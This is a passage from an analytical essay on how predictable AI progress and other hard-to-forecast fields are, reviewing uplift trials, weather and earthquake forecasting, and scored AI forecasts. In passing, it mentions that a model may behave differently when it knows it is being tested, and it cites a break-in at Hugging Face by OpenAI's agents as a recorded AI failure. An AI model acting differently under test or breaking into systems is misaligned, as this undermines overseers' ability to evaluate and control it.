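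This probably made the measured effect too small. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on seven of them and five hours on the other three, so it saves 22 of the 100 hours. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the researchers will measure a 10% saving. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made developers more likely to refuse. And some developers now worked on other things while an AI agent did the task, so neither they nor METR could say exactly how long that task took.

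METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up, but nobody knows by how much. The speedup has a definite value, but it became harder to measure as AI improved. Questions can therefore become harder to answer over time as well as easier. METR is considering shorter and better-paid trials, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. The last design would stop developers from withholding particular tasks, but it might discourage even more of those who rely on AI from taking part. Employers have an advantage because they can decide which tasks their engineers do without AI, whereas METR has to find volunteers.

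Researchers can also look for evidence that doesn't require a comparison group working without AI. Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that AI coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. The calculation assumes that a line of code represents as much work as before, but in METR's first trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more code for work of the same expected length, even though they took longer to finish it.

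### What trials cost

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. That is a lot compared with a survey, but according to the METR post, the virology test cost an estimated $0.4 million to develop, and another well-known biology benchmark (a fixed set of tasks used to score AI systems) cost $2.9 million. The post's author thinks the shortage of people who can run such trials is a bigger obstacle than money.

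Large trials can also take place before a company releases a model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a test of whether an unreleased model gave non-experts more help than the internet with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Over 7,000 people were invited to take part, and the trial produced 527 usable teams.

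The price also looks small next to the possible losses. If an outbreak would cost $1 trillion, a $1.9 million trial is worth its price if it lowers the probability of one by about two in a million. But a trial lowers that probability only if somebody acts on the result, and safeguards take months to build. The METR post therefore advises companies to start building them before a trial shows that they are needed. A company that follows this advice needs a forecast to decide which dangers to prepare for before it has the measurements.

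## What happened in fields once called unpredictable

Scientists have argued for nearly two centuries about what nobody could ever know or predict. Doubters were wrong about the chemistry of stars, partly right about the weather, and so far right about the timing of large earthquakes. Researchers have directly tested whether world politics and individual lives can be predicted, and got opposite results for the two.

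### The chemistry of stars

In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that astronomers could learn the shapes, distances, sizes and motions of the stars, but would never find a way to study their chemical composition. This was a sensible view at the time, because chemists analysed substances by handling them and nobody could get a sample of a star.

The evidence Comte thought unobtainable already existed. William Hyde Wollaston had noticed dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight in 1802, and Joseph von Fraunhofer began mapping them in 1814, but neither could explain them. Around 1860, a few years after Comte's death in 1857, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that each element absorbs and emits light at its own set of wavelengths. Anyone with a good enough spectroscope could then compare the lines in starlight with those of elements in a laboratory.

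A star already has a composition, so its chemistry was unmeasured rather than irreducibly uncertain. Comte had ruled out only one method, taking a sample, but concluded that no method could work.

Astronomers sometimes misinterpreted accurate measurements. In 1864 William Huggins saw strong green lines in the light of the Cat's Eye Nebula that matched no known element, and astronomers attributed them to a new one, "nebulium". Ira Bowen showed in 1927 that the lines come from oxygen atoms that have lost two electrons. Spectra are also limited because a star's light comes from its outer layers, so astronomers have to work out the composition of the core mostly from theory.

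### How weather forecasting became possible

Around 1900, Abbe and Bjerknes proposed calculating future weather from the laws of physics. The British mathematician L. F. Richardson tried this by hand in 1922 and failed badly. Edward Lorenz, who later founded chaos theory, trained as an army forecaster during the Second World War and learned that some outstanding meteorologists believed nobody could forecast the weather from the equations of physics (Emanuel 2011, *Edward Norton Lorenz*). Lorenz still had doubts in the early 1950s.

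By then a group in Princeton had used an electronic computer to reproduce past weather, and in 1954 researchers in Stockholm issued the first real-time computer forecasts. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, found that forecasts for three to ten days ahead had since been gaining about one day of skill per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. Hurricane forecasts improved at least as fast. In 2016, the average error in an Atlantic storm's predicted position five days ahead was smaller than the two-day error in 1990.

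The gains came from several advances. Satellites gave forecasters data from places with few weather stations, and faster computers let them represent the atmosphere in more detail. Forecasters also learned to run many forecasts from slightly different starting states. If 70 of 100 runs produce rain, the forecaster has grounds to put the chance of rain at about 70%. Bauer and colleagues stress that forecasters, unlike most scientists, can compare their predictions with the real weather every day, all over the world, and so find out quickly whether a change to the model helped.

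### Why small errors limit the forecast

Lorenz found a reason to expect a limit to this progress. *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963) showed that a system can follow exact laws and still develop very differently from two slightly different starting states. Weather observations always contain errors, and Lorenz concluded that "precise very-long-range forecasting would seem to be nonexistent" (quoted in Science News, *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years*).

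Suppose an error of size e₀ in the starting state doubles every T days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches E. The forecast then lasts for

t = T × log₂(E/e₀)

days. If the starting temperatures are off by 0.5°C, errors double every five days and a forecast is useless once it is off by 4°C, the error has to double three times and the forecast lasts 15 days. Measuring twice as accurately adds five days. Another five days would require measurements twice as accurate again, so forecasters could always gain more time, but at a steeply rising cost.

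The real atmosphere is probably harder to predict, because errors in small features grow faster. *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) gives an error-doubling time of about five days for early models of large-scale circulation, but only a few minutes for structures the size of thunderstorms. Once forecasters have measured the large features well, most of the remaining errors are in the small ones, where they grow quickly and spread to the large ones. If the first halving of the error adds five days to the forecast, the next adds two and a half, and each later one adds half as much as the one before, even perfect instruments could never add more than ten days in total. This kind of finite limit is the strict meaning of "butterfly effect" in meteorology.

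The usual figure for the limit of weather prediction is about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces it to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, which extrapolated it from a five-day doubling time for errors in a crude early computer model.

Better models later produced a similar result. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, published in 2019, Zhang, Sun and colleagues ran sets of ten forecasts from six starting dates, with starting errors only a tenth as large as those of real forecasts. The runs that began in late December 2015 disagreed completely after 15 days, and one predicted slightly warm weather in northern Europe when it was in fact very cold. Zhang and colleagues estimated that real forecasts were useful for about ten days, up from seven days thirty years earlier, and that cutting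 starting errors tenfold would add at most five more days.

A tenfold cut amounts to 3.3 halvings, so on this estimate each halving adds about a day and a half. At one day per decade, forecasters would need about fifty years to gain the remaining five days. But the estimate describes how quickly a model's forecasts diverge from each other, so its accuracy depends on the model's.

The limit also depends on what is being predicted. According to Bauer and colleagues, it is hours to days for small-scale events, one to two weeks for severe weather, about a month for large-scale patterns, and about a season for unusual conditions in the global circulation.

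### AI models and the two-week limit

Experts also underestimated how well forecasts could be made by learning from past weather without using the equations. By one estimate, this would require about 10³⁰ years of records. But AI models trained on about 40 years of records now beat the best physics-based models on many common measures, as Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*.

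The old estimate assumed that forecasters would search the records for a day almost identical to today and copy what happened next. Such close matches are extremely rare. Neural networks instead learn general rules for how one state of the atmosphere turns into the next, and can apply what they learn in one region to another. The estimate may have been reasonable for matching past days, but, like Comte's claim, it ruled out only one method.

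Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the models also do well because their training data contain few of the small, fast processes that make errors grow, so the models learn only the average effect of these processes on larger weather patterns. The version of the AI model Pangu-Weather that moves forward 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that moves one hour at a time gives them for only 2.0 days. This comparison is not conclusive, because the hourly version takes 24 times as many steps and can add a new error at each one. In a simplified mathematical system, though, models trained on complete data also forecast the large scales worse.

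AI weather models are poor at predicting extremes that have no precedent in their training records, which are often the events people most need to be warned about. This weakness also matters for other uses of past data.

Vonich and Hakim used an AI model called GraphCast to challenge the two-week limit on weather forecasting. For 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the starting state to bring the model's forecast as close as possible to the weather that followed. This cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, and every forecast improved substantially. In 61 forecasts adjusted over a longer period, useful skill lasted 27.5 days.

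Vonich and Hakim needed to know the weather of the following weeks to find the right starting state, so these were not real forecasts. They present the result as proof that such states exist, and leave open whether anyone could find them in time. Part of the adjustment made up for flaws in GraphCast. When they gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, the error on day four fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

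In their next study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), Vonich and Hakim left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, and the forecasts improved by a similar amount. This makes the earlier result even harder to interpret, because a better fit to past weather does not show whether the observations or the model were wrong. They partly separated the two kinds of error by accepting only changes to the starting state that also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts.

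Errors at the scale of small storms are supposed to limit weather forecasts to two weeks, but GraphCast does not represent storms that small. Vonich and Hakim suggest that these errors may affect large-scale weather only weakly. If so, the true limit is longer, but nobody has yet shown this with forecasts made in advance.

Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that the company's model predicts tropical cyclones three days ahead as well as earlier models did two days ahead, a gain that would normally take about a decade. In 2025 the model helped the US National Hurricane Center predict that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and hit Jamaica. Its success surprised specialists, who had thought that predicting a storm's strength required much more detailed data than the model used.

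Some uncertainty about hurricanes may nevertheless be irreducible. Kieu, Cai and Fan (2021), in *Detecting chaos in hurricane intensity*, estimate that errors in predicting a storm's strength double every one to five hours, which would limit forecasts to about 18 to 24 hours once the storm has reached its maximum strength. Google DeepMind's results are compatible with this limit, since forecasters may be able to predict several days ahead that a weak storm will become a strong one, even if they cannot predict how its strength will then vary from day to day.

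### Earthquakes

Seismologists were more hopeful about prediction in the 1970s than they are now. In 1975, after a series of smaller earthquakes, Chinese officials evacuated the city of Haicheng before a large one struck. The next year an earthquake struck Tangshan without official warning and killed about a quarter of a million people.

Moderate earthquakes struck near Parkfield, California, about every 22 years between 1857 and 1966. The US Geological Survey expected the next one by 1993 and installed instruments around the area. The earthquake came in 2004, and the instruments recorded no clear warning sign.

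In 1997 Robert Geller and three colleagues published "Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted" in *Science*. They meant that nobody could give the time, place and size of a particular large earthquake precisely enough to justify an alarm. A century of searching had produced no reliable warning sign. They also argued from theory that any small earthquake might grow into a large one, and that whether it does may depend on fine details of the rock over a wide area, deep underground, where nobody can measure them.

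Seismologists still have no method for raising such alarms, but they can say a good deal about earthquakes as a group. After a large earthquake, the rate of aftershocks falls roughly in proportion to the time that has passed. If the rate on day t is K/t, the expected number between days a and b is

K × ln(b/a)

About as many aftershocks occur between days 10 and 100 as between days 1 and 10. Earthquakes also become about ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude. If 60 aftershocks of magnitude 4 or more occurred between days 1 and 10, seismologists should expect about 60 more by day 100, of which about six will reach magnitude 5 and an average of 0.6 will reach magnitude 6. The chance of at least one of magnitude 6 or more is 1 − e^(−0.6), or about 45%. This forecast can't be used to predict the day of a large aftershock, but it is useful to a city deciding whether to let people back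 into damaged buildings.

Long-run forecasts are useful in a similar way. The US Geological Survey and its partners put the probability of an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the San Francisco Bay Area between 2014 and 2043 at 72%. If the risk is constant over time, the chance on any given day is only about one in 8,600. The forecast justifies stronger buildings, but the daily risk is far too low to justify an evacuation.

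Geller and colleagues have therefore been right about alarms so far, and seismologists made progress by answering a different question. Nobody has proved that the remaining uncertainty is irreducible. An instrument that could measure stress along a fault many kilometres down might reduce it, but nobody knows how to build one.

### World politics

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the experts on average did hardly better than well-informed non-specialists and worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

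A sceptic could have stopped there, since Keynes had already named the prospect of a European war as something about which nobody could calculate a probability. But IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, wanted better forecasts and paid for a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. Commoncog's *Forecasting Under Uncertainty* quotes the reasoning behind it from an article by Tetlock and Joseph Cerniglia. Even if every political event is unique, people can collect all the supposedly unique events into one set and score forecasts about them. If the forecasts are meaningless, four things should be impossible:

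- finding people who consistently forecast better than others
- training people to improve
- building teams that perform well
- designing a formula that beats a simple average of everyone's forecasts

All four turned out to be possible. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that Tetlock's team beat the tournament's control forecast, a simple average from another group of volunteers, by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. Part of the gain came from identifying the best forecasters and giving their answers more weight. Training alone had a much smaller effect, around 10%.

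The gains also had a limited time range. Most of the questions were about events less than a year away. Within that range, superforecasters forecasting 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary participants forecasting 100 days ahead. According to Commoncog's summary of Tetlock's research, forecasts more than five years ahead are no better than chance.

In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues examined experts' predictions from 1988 and 1997, which looked up to 25 years ahead at two things that change slowly. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. How far ahead people can predict politics therefore depends on the subject, much as how far ahead they can predict weather depends on the size of the weather feature.

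### Individual lives

In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020, 160 teams used thousands of facts about each child to try to predict six outcomes, including school grades, eviction and a parent losing a job. Even with that much data, the best entries scored only about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, where 1 would be perfect prediction.

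The organisers compared these entries with a simple model that used only four facts about each family, and the best entries did only slightly better. The best algorithm's score of 0.19 for grades corresponds to only a 10% reduction in the typical error, because √(1 − 0.19) = 0.9. The teams' predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes, so choosing a different algorithm would probably not have helped much.

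Lundberg and colleagues later used interviews to trace part of the failure to facts the surveys had missed and to events after the last survey.

As with life insurance, forecasts for groups can still be good. Suppose a model's typical error for one child's grade average is 0.6 points. If the errors are independent and cancel out on average, the typical error for the average of 1,000 children is 0.6/√1,000, or about 0.02 points. A school district could plan with the group forecast, though a teacher could learn little from it about one pupil.

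### What allowed some fields to improve

The five fields differ in what people achieved and in what they still cannot do.

| Field | What doubters ruled out | What helped | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars | Any knowledge of their chemistry | Spectroscopes, and a theory of what the lines mean | Direct analysis of a star's core |
| Weather | Forecasts calculated from the equations | Satellites, computers, physics and daily checks | Day-to-day weather beyond about two weeks |
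| Earthquakes | Alarms before a particular large earthquake | Statistical rules drawn from many small ones | The date of a particular large earthquake |
| World politics | Meaningful probabilities for unique events | Many scored questions, training and teamwork | Most events several years ahead |
| Individual lives | No famous prohibition | Little so far | Most of the difference between one child and another |

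Weather forecasters had good instruments, a well-tested theory, and new results every day. Astronomers needed only an instrument and a theory to interpret its readings, because they were measuring something that already existed. Political forecasters had almost no theory, but they answered hundreds of questions and learned the results within months.

Many trials and quick feedback aren't always enough to make a field predictable. Seismologists record small earthquakes every day and still cannot predict the large ones, probably because they cannot measure the stress in the rock or lack a theory that connects it to when the rock will fail. The Fragile Families teams had a large set of records, but nobody could tell them which facts mattered, and the outcomes came six years after the last survey.

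People also made progress by changing the question. Seismologists turned from asking when an earthquake will happen to asking how often earthquakes happen, and weather forecasters replaced a single forecast with a probability. Answers to the new questions are often good enough for making decisions, but they don't answer the old ones. A field can look more successful than it is if people forget that the question has changed.

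### Remembering only the doubters who were wrong

These histories cannot show how often claims of unpredictability turn out to be false. Comte's claim is famous because astronomers refuted it so soon, and people rarely tell stories about similar claims that have not yet been refuted. Five fields are also far too few to estimate a rate.

In 1872 the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond declared that science would never explain the ultimate nature of matter or how consciousness arises. Physicists have since learned a great deal about matter, but scientists still do not agree on how consciousness arises. He may still be proved wrong, since a long delay does not show that a question is unanswerable, but his case should be counted alongside Comte's.

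People also forget the mistakes of optimists. One was the Parkfield earthquake forecast. Another was the belief of some statisticians in the 1950s that simple regressions would predict the weather at least as well as the equations of physics. Lorenz doubted this, and his test of it led to the discovery of chaos.

A fairer test has people choose the questions before they know the answers, as the intelligence tournament and the Fragile Families Challenge did. The tournament showed more predictability than sceptics expected, while the challenge showed less than many researchers had hoped. These mixed results give no reason to assume in advance that doubts about predicting AI are mistaken.

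### Which AI questions have the same advantages

Questions about AI differ widely in how far they share the conditions that helped other fields.

| Question | Instrument | Theory | Repeated trials | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well an existing model does on a given test | Yes | Not needed for the score | Thousands | Within hours |
| How much AI speeds up one company's engineers | Yes, if they will do some work without AI | Little | Hundreds of tasks | Within weeks |
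| What new models will be able to do next year | Partly | Rough scaling laws | Several new models a year | Within months |
| Whether a model behaves well when it sees no sign of a test | No reliable one | Little | Thousands | Uncertain, since bad behaviour may go unnoticed |
| Whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 | No | Disputed | None | Too late to be useful |

The first two questions resemble the chemistry of stars because their answers already exist. Forecasts for next year resemble those in the intelligence tournament in time range and speed of feedback. Weather forecasters can improve the same method for decades because the atmosphere obeys the same physics every year, but AI developers change their models every few months, so a method that worked for the last generation may fail for the next.

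Researchers studying whether a model behaves well outside tests are in some ways where Fraunhofer was in 1814, when he mapped dark lines in the sun's spectrum without knowing what caused them. They can record everything a model writes and much of what happens inside it, but they have no complete theory of what the records mean. Unlike astronomers, they can run the same model thousands of times under slightly different conditions. But a model may behave differently when it is being tested, a problem astronomers never faced with stars.

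Estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe looks most like forecasting earthquakes, but without the statistics that make earthquake forecasts useful. Seismologists can estimate the rate of large earthquakes from the rate of small ones because they have checked how the two rates are related using many thousands of events. AI developers have begun to record small failures, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but nobody has shown that the frequency of AI accidents falls regularly with their size, or that a catastrophe would be a larger version of the failures seen so far.

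## What forecasters said about AI and what happened

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, offered prizes to forecasters for predicting AI's scores on four benchmarks over the next four years. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best model at the time scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and about 50% by 2025. A Google model reached 50.3% in June 2022. On MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, they expected 57.1% after a year, and the best model got 67.5%. But progress was slower than they expected on a test of how well image-recognition systems resist attempts to fool them.

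A larger tournament from the same period had more mixed results. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus in 2019. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. If forecasts have no bias, the true value should fall in each tenth of the forecast range about a tenth of the time. The forecasts passed this test overall, but only because opposite errors cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise and overestimated how fast computing power and the number of papers would grow.

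Prieto doubts that much can be learned about AI from the second group of questions, since some of them were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. The forecasts were also not very good. About 70% of them beat a forecast that spread the probability evenly over the permitted range, and their average score was well below Metaculus's average for similar questions on all subjects.

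Surveys of AI researchers have also varied in accuracy. In 2016, 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later judged their answers "just right" overall. The next survey, in mid-2022, was less accurate. Within months, ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do things the researchers had expected to take years, such as writing an essay for a school history class.

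### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is best known for its forecasts of extinction, but its 169 participants also answered many short-run questions. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the answers with the forecasts. These are the probabilities that participants gave to what happened in AI:

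| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress in both fields, so they were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Across all 38 questions, the two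 groups were about equally accurate.

Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have done badly on the four AI outcomes, where even the forecasters expected too little change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

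The organisers had hoped to learn whose views on extinction to trust. They found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk, so neither worried nor unworried participants can claim a better record. But the test was weak, because scores on 38 questions depend partly on luck, which makes any real correlation look smaller. If half of the variance in scores were luck, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.3 × √0.5 = 0.21. Most of the questions were also not about AI, so the result doesn't show whether people who are good at forecasting AI tend to hold a particular view of the risk.

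### A survey of forecasts for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. Most had found the survey through social media or a newsletter, and they expected rapid change. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, helped to compare their forecasts with the outcomes:

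| Quantity | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
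| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were fairly good, especially given how much most scores changed in one year. The largest miss was on hacking. Epoch AI concludes from participants' reasons that some had not extended the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might alarm the public.

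The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was around 30% too low before the announcement and 10% too high after it, so the errors offset each other in the overall median.

Some participants also gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. Between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the answer on the benchmarks, but only 58% did on revenue. Participants who expected human-level AI sooner were no more accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected it later. As in the 2022 tournament, one-year forecasts did not show whose view of the more distant future was right.

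### The expert panel's forecasts for 2026

Murphy and colleagues reported that the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2025 mostly expected much slower progress than the heads of AI companies did. One of the panel's later forecasts for 2026 almost came true before the survey closed.

METR's time horizon is the length of software task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that an AI system completes with a given success rate. When the survey for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* opened on 20 April 2026, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

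The experts' forecast implies a doubling about every seven months. At that pace, AI would have reached 3 hours and 6 minutes around the start of December. But *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) dates the three-hour mark to April. If so, the model that nearly fulfilled the forecast existed when many panellists answered, or very soon afterwards. So part of their error was about the present, and an earlier measurement could have prevented it.

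Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, joined the panel in August 2025. Todd's forecasts for two benchmarks were higher than most other panellists' but still much too low. On FrontierMath, Todd predicted 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but AI scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year earlier. Todd's forecast for the time horizon, six hours by the end of 2026, was better and looked on track in October.

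Todd also scored other people's forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests it would have worked well to assume that whatever these executives promised within six months would take six to 18 months. This is one panellist's selection of forecasts rather than a full accuracy report, and a different selection might look less one-sided.

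### How the AI 2027 scenario fared

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI automates programming in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The group later graded its forecast by comparing how long real progress took with how long the same progress took in the story. At a pace of 50%, AI would need a year to make the progress it makes in six months of the story.

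AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that AI progress through the end of 2025 went at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concern computing power, and counting all 15 equally gives an average pace of 75% and a median of 84%.

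The *AI 2027 Tracker*, an outside count, has the same difficulty. In April 2026 it listed 27 of the scenario's 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. Four were behind, and the other 22 were still emerging or too early to test. The 27 are 51% of all the predictions but 87% of the 31 with a clear verdict.

By October 2026, Todd estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027* and called the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts. It predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures, whereas most of the other forecasts Todd examined were too slow. *AI 2027* described what its authors thought was the single most likely course of events, and their median dates were later, so missing the scenario's dates is not quite the same as missing a median forecast.

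Its authors moved their own forecast dates later during 2025. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had changed little. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all thought that AI would probably be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027. Kokotajlo, who had expected this sooner than the others, had previously given it a 50% chance before 2029. Their forecasts moved more than a year earlier, mainly because of METR's new estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic.

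### Whether the misses show irreducible uncertainty

A forecast can fail even when people had the evidence for a better one, so these misses don't show that nobody can predict AI progress. For FrontierMath, the AI Digest participants, answering around the start of 2025, correctly predicted 40% for the end of that year. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, answered in August 2025 and predicted only 32% for the end of 2026. The AI Digest median may have been lucky, but a less expert group avoided the panel's error with older information, so the error must have been avoidable.

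Errors that all fall on one side look especially easy to correct. If e is the forecast minus the outcome, then over any set of questions

average of e² = (average of e)² + variance of e

A forecaster who knew the average error could remove the first term on the right, the squared average error, by shifting every forecast by the same amount. The second term would remain, and it might still include other kinds of mistakes. On the four benchmarks in the 2025 survey with percentage scores, the median forecasts missed by +7.1, −20, −12.6 and −0.7 points. The average error is −6.6 points, and its square is 28% of the average squared error, so even the best shift, chosen in hindsight, would have left the other 72%.

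Todd's misses were more one-sided. Todd says people tend to make the mistake of reading a rise from 2% to 4% as a gain of only two points. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, that rise is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Scores cannot pass 100%, so it is safer to extrapolate the odds, s/(1 − s), where s is the score. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. After another two years, it would reach 12% if it kept gaining two points every six months, but 42% if its odds kept growing by the same factor.

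Using the wrong scale can't fully explain the forecasting errors. In Steinhardt's contest, forecasters in effect predicted that the odds of a correct answer on MATH would roughly double in a year, but the odds grew about 13-fold. Someone using the right scale would still have had to predict much faster progress.

Todd's other explanation shows that a reasonable forecaster can also be wrong in the same direction on every question. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether that would last. Todd's forecasts were often about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Suppose the old trend implies a score of 30% on each of ten benchmarks, the new one implies 60%, and each trend has an even chance of continuing. A forecaster who predicts 45% on all ten will be either 15 points too low every time or 15 points too high every time. All ten errors come from the same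 uncertainty about the trend, so if they were all too low, it would be a mistake to treat them as a bias and raise all later forecasts by 15 points.

More generally, if the errors on n questions have an average correlation of ρ with each other, they carry about as much information about bias as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With 20 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.9. Adding more benchmarks could never raise it above two.

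The same problem affects the comparison between groups in the 2022 tournament, because all four AI outcomes depended on better language models. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 on the experts' figures. The results would then favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If the outcomes were as closely linked as the figures allow, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The results would then favour the experts by less than 4 to 1.

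Forecasters underestimated benchmark progress in the Metaculus tournament, in Steinhardt's contest, in the 2022 tournament and on the expert panel. The 2025 survey had mixed results, and *AI 2027* mostly predicted faster progress than occurred. Separate years provide better evidence than extra benchmarks from the same year, but these periods overlap, and MATH and MMLU appear in two of the contests, so there are perhaps three or four independent cases. People are also more likely to write about a forecast that failed badly. Forecasters probably do tend to underestimate benchmark progress, but the record is too thin to say how much they should correct for it.

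Todd reports fixing both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecasting more accurately since. That record covers only one person over a few months, but it is what we would expect if much of the error was correctable. This evidence suggests that benchmark scores can be forecast a year ahead, though with wide error. The date of the next change in trend is harder to forecast, and part of that difficulty may be irreducible, although people inside the companies see the results of new methods first.

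### Test scores and effects on the world

Forecasts of AI's effects outside tests have erred in both directions. The AI Digest participants expected about half the revenue that the three companies were earning by the end of 2025, and about three times as much public concern as Americans expressed. According to Todd, most of the expert panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they had passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on total output or employment by this point.

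Some of the revenue error came from a starting figure that was too low. The survey gave participants a figure of $4.7 billion, which included an OpenAI number from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the end-of-2024 total at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion, or 3.4 times the starting figure. Applying the same growth to the correct figure would have given a forecast of about $22 billion and closed 40% of the gap between the forecast and the actual revenue. The rest of the error came from revenue growing almost fivefold in a year, which even this unusually optimistic group did not expect.

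Survey participants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Their median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Three questions are far too few to judge by, and the answers depended on how one company applied its own rules. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped that category during the year.

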